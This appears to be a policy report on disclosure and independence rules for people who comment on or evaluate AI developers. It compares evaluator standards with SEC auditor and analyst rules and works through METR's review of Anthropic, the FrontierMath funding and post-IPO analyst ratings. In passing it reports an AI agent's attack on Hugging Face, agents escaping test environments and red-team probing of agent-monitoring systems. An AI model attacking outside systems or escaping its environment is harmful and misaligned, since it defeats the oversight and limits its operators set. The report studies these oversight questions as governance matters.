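A law requiring everyone who speaks publicly about AI to disclose their finances would face First Amendment problems, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. How much disclosure the government can require depends on the kind of speech.

In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to make factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to preventing deception. A rule requiring AI companies to state facts about their own products would have a good chance of passing this test.

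xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is contesting a rule of this kind. A California law, AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI is appealing.

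For speech that isn't advertising, the leading case is *Riley* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for a donation, what share of their past collections had reached the charities. The disclosure was true, financial and relevant, but the Supreme Court struck down the rule because it forced fundraisers to alter protected speech. The Court suggested that the state could publish the figures itself, and said a state could still require fundraisers to reveal that they were professionals.

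A law requiring essayists to list every AI holding would closely resemble North Carolina's. A law requiring only a short statement, such as "the author works for an AI company," would be easier to defend, and so would a public register that required no disclosure in the essay itself. The analyst rules avoid most of the First Amendment difficulty because they apply to licensed firms recommending securities to customers. Journals, employers and conferences avoid it too, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

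| Speaker | Law that applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer addressing investors | Section 11; Rule 10b-5 | Vague promises, sincere opinions, most hedged forecasts |
| Developer discussing catastrophic risk | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Reasonable good-faith claims; penalties are small |
| Developer addressing customers | FTC Act; state consumer laws | Opinions about AI in general, requests to lawmakers |
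| Employee posting personally | Rule 10b-5; endorsement guides for product praise | Shares the employee owns when discussing AI risk |
| Paid promoter | Section 17(b); endorsement guides | Payment for opinions that promote no security or product |
| Investor or fund manager | Rule 10b-5; scalping cases; holdings reports | An undisclosed stake behind a sincere forecast |
| Newsletter writer | Rule 10b-5; scalping cases | Adviser's duty to disclose conflicts, because of *Lowe* |
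| Academic, campaigner or think-tank writer | Usually none beyond general fraud law | Grants, salaries, shares and future jobs |

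## Independence rules for AI evaluators and auditors

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the statutes and shows that American law is only beginning to address AI evaluators' conflicts of interest. In September 2026 California created an official designation for evaluators, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to hire a "financially independent" auditor every year starting in 2028. So far, evaluators and researchers have written most of the rules.

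### The rule for financial auditors

Several of these rules borrow from the rules for accountants who audit listed companies. The SEC's auditor independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, starts with a general test. An auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't be impartial.

The rule then bans particular conflicts. Members of the audit team, their spouses and their dependents may not own any of the client's shares directly. The fee may not depend on what the audit finds. The firm may not keep the client's books, design its accounting systems or sell it several other services. The lead partner must give up the client after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client within about a year of working on the audit, the firm can lose its independence.

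Congress required much of this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in one year. Companies still pay their own auditors, and Congress only moved the hiring decision from a company's executives to a committee of its independent directors.

### AEF-1

The main standard for AI evaluators is AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard covers evaluators' independence, their access to the system and what they must reveal about the evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed to AEF-1.

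Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. People should not take part in evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This share rule is close to the SEC's.

The rules on jobs are looser. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. It misses anyone who left the developer last month, consulted for it last year or is waiting for a job offer. According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company in autumn 2026, and the checklist answer was still "no".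 Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it.

Financial auditors face stricter rules. Their professional code requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to report it and leave the engagement. Under the SEC's rule, a client's former employee may join the auditing firm but may not help audit any period when they worked for the client.

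Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets a developer own part of an evaluator that tests a rival. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but still allows Goodfire to assess OpenAI. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

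Some critics would hold AI evaluators to a stricter standard than financial auditors. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before testing its models. The SEC's ban on auditors owning any shares in a client doesn't cover an auditor's sister either. Her shares would matter only if she owned more than 5% of the client, and a job there would matter only if it affected the client's accounts.

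### Proposals for audits and embedded assessments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential information. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that cooling-off periods apply to people moving in either direction between the industry and its auditors. The SEC's cooling-off rule is narrower and mainly concerns auditors who take senior financial jobs at their clients.

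Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. Current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Even a completely independent auditor may therefore be repeating the company's account.

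Embedded assessments are meant to reduce that reliance by giving outside evaluators the access an employee has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early ones. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

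Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control of them. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the removals affected its conclusions. A financial auditor needs no such arrangement, because a listed company has to publish the auditor's opinion in full. Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods, but as a way to protect developers' trade secrets.

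The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, comes closer to the SEC's rule. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. On September 18, the day the forum published the letter, Anthropic announced that it would build an evaluation practice with Accenture, a consulting firm that had agreed in 2025 to help sell Claude to large companies. Whether this arrangement meets the forum's condition on business ties depends on how separate the new practice is from Accenture's other work.

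Kalkar and colleagues propose the most far-reaching funding rules. Under their plan, developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it for reaching agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Evaluators could not sell advice on fixing the problems they find. The plan would also extend evaluation to hospitals, schools and other users of AI, which would create more work for evaluators. Some of the group belong to Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, so the proposal is in their own interest.

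| Conflict | SEC rule for auditors | Rules and proposals for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the client's shares | Banned for the audit team, spouses and dependents | AEF-1: people with direct shares, or whose immediate family has them, sit out |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Banned | AI Evaluator Forum, Kalkar and colleagues: banned |
| Other work for the client | Many services banned | AI Evaluator Forum: no other significant business |
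| Changing jobs | Limits on moves in both directions | AEF-1: asks about current jobs; Brundage and colleagues: cooling-off both ways |
| Client chooses and pays | Allowed, through independent directors | Kalkar and colleagues: a common fund |
| Client edits the report | No | Charnock and colleagues: narrow redactions only |

### Dependence on money and access

AI developers pay for some evaluations and invite unpaid evaluators to do others. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers set the terms in both cases. They compare the paid evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another.

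Charitable funding avoids reliance on the developer's money but creates other interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, links many of the forum's members to former AI company employees and to donors from effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on catastrophic AI risk. Donations are also too unpredictable to support a large field, according to *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press. The article suggests that developers pool money through the Frontier Model Forum, but that is the developers' own industry body.

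Evaluators can depend on a developer without taking money from it. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even a nonprofit that takes no fees may lose the access it needs for future evaluations if it publishes a harsh report. Stock analysts depended on companies for early news in much the same way until Regulation FD.

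Kalkar and colleagues propose weakening the developer's control over access. The evaluator would list the evidence it needs, an oversight body would check that the list was reasonable, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to regulate than financial ties. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* on the "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often share networks and views about AI risk. Disclosing shares and salaries would not reveal this entanglement.

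### METR's review of Anthropic

Under one such arrangement, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey Anthropic had cited (METR 2026).

METR returned on August 12 and stayed until October 29. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

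In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A confidential version, which METR read, was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

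In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers had no way to know how close the call was. An analyst choosing between "hold" and "sell" might shade a close call in the same way. The understatement doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic exaggerates AI's power in order to sell shares, because an advertiser would have rounded up. But a developer also has a reason to say it is below its own warning threshold.

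On November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models cut one of METR's main measures from 1.9 to 1.4.

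Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than Charnock and colleagues propose. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

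METR depended on Anthropic for access, yet it published two unfavourable reviews in six months and was invited back after the first. Such dependence therefore need not silence an evaluator. METR may still have held something back, because a softened report with the same redactions would look much the same from outside. METR is also not a typical evaluator, since it can afford to work without a fee. Redactions also vary. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company had removed anything important beyond what the report noted, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

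### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

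The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. The messages to METR, and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke the same policies, would help decide between these explanations. Without that evidence, the case doesn't establish retaliation.

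The independence rules mostly concern the evaluator's own staff, which is a weakness because embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from the developer's employees, whom the developer can fire. The analyst rules ban retaliation against an analyst who writes unfavourable research, but an AI evaluator's sources would need protection as well. If OpenAI's staff are now more careful with METR, METR's next report could be less informative even if METR is as independent as before.

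### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that many mathematicians had helped write. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its FrontierMath paper. It had not previously told the public, or many of the mathematicians, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

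A post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the funding in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. He said it could not disclose the partnership until around o3's launch and should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

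Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. The harm was that readers treated o3's score as a result on an independent test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Mathematicians who might have objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was paying and who could see their work.

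The held-back solutions are more useful to readers than the disclosure, because readers can't work out from disclosure alone how much to discount the score. If a company's model does much better on problems whose answers the company has than on equally hard problems whose answers it doesn't have, that is evidence of contamination.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that its funder, OpenAI, had released to the public. Epoch published a score of about 10% of the problems solved, much lower than OpenAI's figure of 25%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power, and that the two tests used different sets of problems.

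### Comparing evaluators by who pays them

These cases show that conflicts exist, that evaluators sometimes publish findings their funders or hosts would not have chosen to publish, and that contracts can keep both funding and evidence secret. They can't show how much payment changes an evaluator's findings, because each case involved only one evaluator working under one set of terms.

Kalkar and colleagues base their case for a common fund on precedents in other industries, not on a comparison of paid and unpaid AI evaluators. One precedent, the compulsory fee that American companies pay to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is weaker than it looks, because the fee supports the inspection of auditors and each company still pays its own auditor.

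Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some factories to a different system. A central pool paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers chose each factory's auditor, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though true emissions were often higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and those factories then polluted less.

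The new system combined three changes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid. It also relied on rechecking emissions, which have a true value that an inspector can measure. AI capability tests could be rechecked in a similar way. Two evaluators could test the same model, one assigned at random and paid from a common fund, the other chosen and paid by the developer. A third team could then rerun a sample of the tests.

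Such a study would be difficult in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories. Researchers would have to compare individual tests across many model releases, and the same few evaluators would probably appear in both groups being compared. Judgements such as "catastrophic risk is low" would be even harder to study, because the third team could only offer another opinion.

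## Applying the analyst rules to AI, rule by rule

The analyst rules already cover some people who comment on AI developers. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic did so in November. Any brokerage analyst who rates either company must follow Rule 2241.

### Anthropic's banks and their analysts

Anthropic (2026) named 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, when it closed its offering. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that bankers earned more than $500 million in fees on the deal.

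Analysts at Anthropic's underwriters will probably start publishing in mid-December. Rule 2241 lets them start after ten days, but banks customarily wait 25. Most of SpaceX's underwriters published around July 7, 25 days after it began trading on June 12 (Cabili 2026, *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*). Anthropic began trading on November 19, so its 25 days end on December 14.

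The early ratings reported in the news came from firms outside the deal, such as Needham, Wedbush, Canaccord and Baird. By December 1, at least a dozen analysts rated Anthropic's shares a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

These analysts have talked mostly about growth. Needham's Scott Berg called the shares a "steal" after they fell below the offer price, and pointed to companies' demand for Anthropic's coding tools, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*. When Anthropic delayed its next model to work on safety and security, a Wedbush analyst told clients not to expect "material impacts" on revenue unless the delay grew. That is reasonable advice for investors, because a stock report is about a share price, and a danger to the public is relevant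 to it only if it would cost the company money. Even where the analyst rules apply in full, they therefore produce little advice about whether a model is safe.

The quiet period didn't keep the underwriters' optimism out of the news either. On November 25 Chittum quoted a Goldman Sachs forecast that Anthropic's revenue would rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027. Goldman may have made the forecast before the offering, but readers saw it while Goldman's analysts still couldn't publish.

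The ratings from SpaceX's underwriters give some idea of what Anthropic's underwriters will say. *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026) reports that 18 of the 23 banks published a view, and all 18 were positive. Their price targets ranged from $190 to $800 when the shares stood at $160. Within days the shares had fallen below the $135 offer price. *SpaceX's First Wall Street Bear Just Placed A Sell Rating* (2026) reports that CFRA, a research firm with no investment bank, had started coverage in June with a sell rating and a $115 target.

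Cabili reported that about two-thirds of all recommendations on SpaceX early on July 7 were buys. Every underwriter was favourable, so at most about two-thirds of the other analysts were. But the numbers are small, and banks may seek work on offerings they already like.

The disclosures that came with these ratings varied in usefulness. William Blair's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation* disclosed that the firm had helped to manage the offering, had received payment from SpaceX in the past year and expected to seek more banking work, but not how much it had been paid. Tully reported that five banks received about 85% of the shares to sell. If fees were proportional to shares, those five averaged about $85 million each before expenses and the other 18, including William Blair, about $4 million, but the standard disclosure would be worded the same for both groups.

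William Blair's ratings percentages are more informative, but only after some arithmetic. The firm rated 73% of companies a buy, 26% a hold and 1% a sell. It had recently done banking work for 13% of the companies rated buy, 2% of those rated hold and none of those rated sell. Clients rated buy therefore made up about 9.5% of all the companies it covered (0.73 × 13%), and clients rated hold about 0.5%. So roughly 95% of clients had a buy rating, against 71% of other companies. William Blair may simply work for companies its analysts admire, but readers can still use the percentages to estimate the direction and size of the gap.

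Analysts outside the Anthropic deal also have something to gain, because OpenAI's executives have said the company may go public as soon as 2027, and brokerages will compete for the work. Dina reported that Anthropic asked some senior bank officers to keep core deal staff away from rivals, including OpenAI, for six months. That may protect Anthropic's secrets, but it doesn't stop a bank that wants OpenAI's business from publishing harsh research on Anthropic.

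### Each tool, for each kind of speaker

Outside the brokerages, somebody would have to adapt the rules. In a related proposal, *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), Strauss and O'Reilly want large private AI companies to report as listed companies do, and all companies to report serious AI incidents to investors promptly. They would keep runaway superintelligence out of corporate filings, and their proposal doesn't cover people who comment on the companies. The table goes beyond their proposal by applying the analyst rules to all four kinds of speaker, an analogy made in this report, and names who could enforce each rule.

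| Tool | Developers | Investors | Commentators | Evaluators | What the evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Adds little, because the main stakes are public | Yes, through publishers and event hosts | Yes, through journals and employers | Yes, through AEF-1 or state designation | Readers discount poorly, but some speakers drop conflicts they can avoid |
| Certification | Yes, through state law, for risk reports | Little use beyond fraud law | Little use | Yes, through contracts | Unclear, because it arrived alongside other rules |
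| Separation of pay | Partly, through the board, for staff who sign risk reports | No | Only by refusing outside fees | Yes, through a common fund | Less bias, but slowly, and mostly where somebody checks |
| Quiet period | No | A limit on trading, through the fund's compliance staff | The same, for those who trade | A gap before changing jobs instead | Waiting doesn't make speakers balanced |
| Published track record | Yes, compiled by outsiders | Yes, compiled by outsiders | Yes, compiled by outsiders | Yes, where others can rerun the tests | Some real change and some relabelling |
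| Ban on retaliation | Yes, through state law, for staff who talk to evaluators | Rarely relevant | Yes, through universities and employers | Yes, through guaranteed access | Little direct evidence |
| Penalties | Yes, through the SEC, FTC and states, for checkable claims | Yes, through the SEC, for fraud and scalping | Rarely, because of the First Amendment | Yes, through loss of designation | Bias falls most where penalties are severe and visible |

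The analyst rules fit evaluators best, especially the Global Settlement's terms for monitors, whom the banks paid but couldn't freely dismiss or hire for other work. California could attach similar conditions to its new designation for evaluators, though developers don't have to use designated evaluators. A developer could also make it easier for an evaluator to be critical by promising access to its next several models before the evaluator writes anything.

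The ban on retaliation needs more rewriting, because it would have to cover the developer's employees too. It should protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions, but it shouldn't let them hand over whatever they like. The developer and evaluator could agree beforehand which subjects are open and send disputes to an arbitrator. Such an agreement would have given both sides a written rule to argue from in the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI, though it wouldn't have settled who was right.

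Separation of pay is the hardest analyst rule to apply to AI developers, because a developer speaks for itself and there is no bank to separate it from. The analyst rules never tried to make companies impartial about their own shares, and it would be odd to expect AI companies to be impartial about their own models. A smaller separation is still possible inside the company. The people who sign a risk report could be paid in cash, or sell their shares on a fixed schedule, and answer to independent directors instead of the executives who sell the model.

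This would probably work slowly. Analysts hired before the Global Settlement kept favouring clients for years under the new pay rules, and star analysts left in larger numbers after they lost their banking bonuses. Safety staff who lost their equity might leave too, perhaps for a rival that still offered it. Staff may also be unable to sell their shares for a while. Anthropic's insiders still had billions of shares locked up after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so those who wanted to remove the conflict by selling in November mostly couldn't.

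The rule would also have to be narrow. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from model-building teams into safety and security work. A rule that kept recent model builders out of all safety work would have blocked the move, but one that covered only the people who sign the risk report would not have.

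A quiet period for safety claims would be a mistake. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to delay reporting it because the developer is about to sell shares. A better rule to borrow is NASD's old limit on analysts' own trading, which ran from 30 days before a report until five days after it. A fund that publishes essays about AI could adopt that limit now, without any new law.

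A track record may be the easiest tool to adopt, because outsiders can compile one without permission. It would list each claim, its date, what evidence would count against it and what happened. Speakers might respond by making fewer checkable claims, much as UBS analysts kept their price-target changes just under the size that triggered a review.

Certification could limit this a little for risk reports. An honest person could have signed Anthropic's public claim that AI had sped up its research less than twofold, but given the company's confidential estimate, would have found it harder to certify that the claim left out nothing likely to change a reader's view.

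### Three disclosures, drafted

The speakers and all the amounts in these examples are invented. In the first, a fund manager publishes an essay predicting that AI will do most office work by the end of 2028. The disclosure might read:

> I run a $2 billion fund. About $800 million of it is in companies that make AI chips or models, and the fund holds no bets against them. If those shares rise 10%, I gain about $17 million. I haven't traded them in the past 30 days and won't for the next five days. I have published six dated forecasts about AI since 2021. Two came true on time, three about 14 months late, and one hasn't come true.

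The $17 million assumes that the manager keeps 20% of outside investors' gains and has $30 million of personal money in the fund. A reader learns that any bias should be towards predicting faster progress, and that the manager doesn't plan to sell shares that week to readers excited by the forecast. The reader doesn't learn whether the manager bought the shares because of the forecast or made the forecast because of the shares.

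The list of old forecasts is more useful than the holdings. With it, a reader could take "the end of 2028" to mean some time between then and early 2030, or possibly never, without guessing at anyone's motives. The list should probably come first, because many readers would treat an $800 million position as a sign of expertise, as blog readers did in the experiment by Sah, Malaviya and Thompson.

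In the second example, the chief executive of a listed developer warns that AI could kill millions of people, and asks for two laws.

> I own 2% of my company and sold $200 million of its shares last month. I first published this estimate of the risk three years before I founded the company. I support a law requiring outside testing. We already pay for such testing, and smaller rivals would find it harder to afford, so I expect the law to help us against them. I also support a limit on how fast companies may train larger models, which I expect to reduce our sales.

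Real stakes of this kind can be larger. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in Anthropic's offering, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). After a sale like that, the seller has less to gain from the next rise in the price, but has already profited from investors' optimism.

From "I own 2%" alone, a reader would learn almost nothing about which way to adjust the warning. The rest of the disclosure lets the reader judge three claims separately. The estimate of the risk is older than the company, so the shares can't have influenced it. The testing law would help the company, so a reader should look for support from people who don't benefit. The speed limit seems to go against the company's interest, which makes the request more credible, as a bank's "sell" rating on its own client would be. But the claim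 that the limit would reduce sales also comes from someone with a stake in the company. A company that is ahead might lose less from a limit than its rivals, and a reader would need an outsider's estimate to know.

In the third example, an evaluator reports that a developer's new model poses a low risk.

> The developer chose us and paid us $1.5 million, a quarter of our income this year. We agreed the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on our findings. We hope to test the next model. The developer removed four passages from this report, one of which bears on our main conclusion. One of our six testers left the project the day they began discussing a job with the developer. We have called 11 of 12 models low-risk when the developer paid us, and five of eight when it didn't.

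The last two sentences are modelled on the ratings percentages that brokerages publish. The evaluator was favourable 92% of the time when the developer paid and 63% when it didn't. This gap is weak evidence of bias. With only 20 models, a gap at least this large in the same direction would turn up by chance about 15% of the time if payment made no difference. Developers with safer models may also be more willing to pay for a test.

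A hospital deciding whether to buy the model should therefore still consider the report. It could ask what the missing passage was about, and ask for a second evaluator, not chosen by the developer, to rerun a few of the tests. The original evaluator's statement that it hopes for more work is less helpful, since nearly every evaluator could truthfully say the same.

### When a speaker could gain either way

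On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported. If caution, boasts about capability and reassurances about safety can all raise the share price, then a reader who knows only that the speaker owns shares can't tell which way a claim is likely to be biased. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, which would mean that even a sincere safety claim can be profitable.

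The 7% rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. Investors were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement from Anthropic, and rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found ways to defeat encryption. Buyers may have valued the capability and not minded the delay.

The objection still holds, but it sets too high a standard for disclosure. If someone is as likely to overstate a danger as to understate it, their figure is still a reader's best guess, though the reader should be less confident in it and look harder for other evidence. The direction of the bias is also often clear for a single claim even when it isn't for the speaker as a whole, which is why the chief executive's disclosure deals with each law separately.

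### Claims that no share price will settle

Even several years without a catastrophe would do little to settle an argument about risk. Suppose a developer says that each of its models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a critic says 3%. The chance that ten models would cause no catastrophe is about 90% if the developer is right (0.99 to the tenth power) and 74% if the critic is. After ten models without a catastrophe, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should give the developer only a 55% chance of being right. Evidence that weak is of little use for judging a track record or deciding on a penalty.

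Both tools can still work for the smaller claims that support the overall one. A developer can say how many times its agents escaped a test environment, whether it ran a promised test before release, or what result would make it stop. Outsiders can check these claims within months, and California's case against OpenAI rests on assurances like these. For the overall judgement that risk is low, it makes more sense to separate the people who make it from the money that depends on it than to use penalties.

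### Interests that nobody lists

Financial disclosures leave out friendship, ambition, ideology and pride. A commentator who has predicted disaster for ten years would be embarrassed if AI turned out well, and one who has mocked those predictions would be embarrassed by a disaster. Requiring people to list such interests would not work, because everyone has some and nobody can verify them. A rule can instead require speakers to disclose facts, such as whether they live with, are related to or are discussing a job with someone at the company. Open Philanthropy disclosed facts of this kind on its 2017 grant page. For beliefs, a second opinion from someone with the opposing view is a better remedy than more disclosure.

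Financial ties create the opposite difficulty because they are too widespread. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, Dina reported. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. An academic who advises any of them has an indirect tie to Anthropic. So do many people with pensions, since MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, planned to add Anthropic to its global ones at the end of November. A workable rule would need a minimum threshold, as Rule 2241 has for a brokerage's holdings. It might exempt broad index funds and require disclosure of any single tie worth more than a month's pay, though any such threshold would be arbitrary.

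### Disclosure as an excuse not to listen

A list of interests can give opponents an excuse to dismiss an argument without answering it. In Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment, doctors had less confidence in company-funded trials however rigorous the trials were. This problem may be worse in AI than in medicine, because many of the people who know frontier models well have worked for a developer, taken a grant from a funder worried about AI, or both. Readers who dismissed all of them would have to rely on people who know less.

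The more a claim depends on trust, the more its author should therefore disclose. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on what shares its author owns. A policy essay depends somewhat more on trust, because the writer may have left out the best counterargument. A risk report based on evidence that only the evaluator and the developer have seen depends almost entirely on trust. So a sentence or two of disclosure may be enough for an essayist, but the evaluator should publish something like the full draft above.

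The shortage of independent experts is a more practical worry. Financial auditing offers a partial answer, because an auditor has to be independent only of the client. A former OpenAI engineer could test an Anthropic model, but there are so few frontier developers that the engineer's old employer is also the client's rival, and readers would need to know that. The shortage may not matter much while evaluations are rare, since METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff. It could matter in Illinois once compulsory annual audits begin in 2028. If the state's definition of "financially independent" excluded nearly everyone qualified, the state would do better to accept a qualified evaluator who declared their ties and worked for a fixed fee, with a second team rerunning some of the tests, than an unqualified one.
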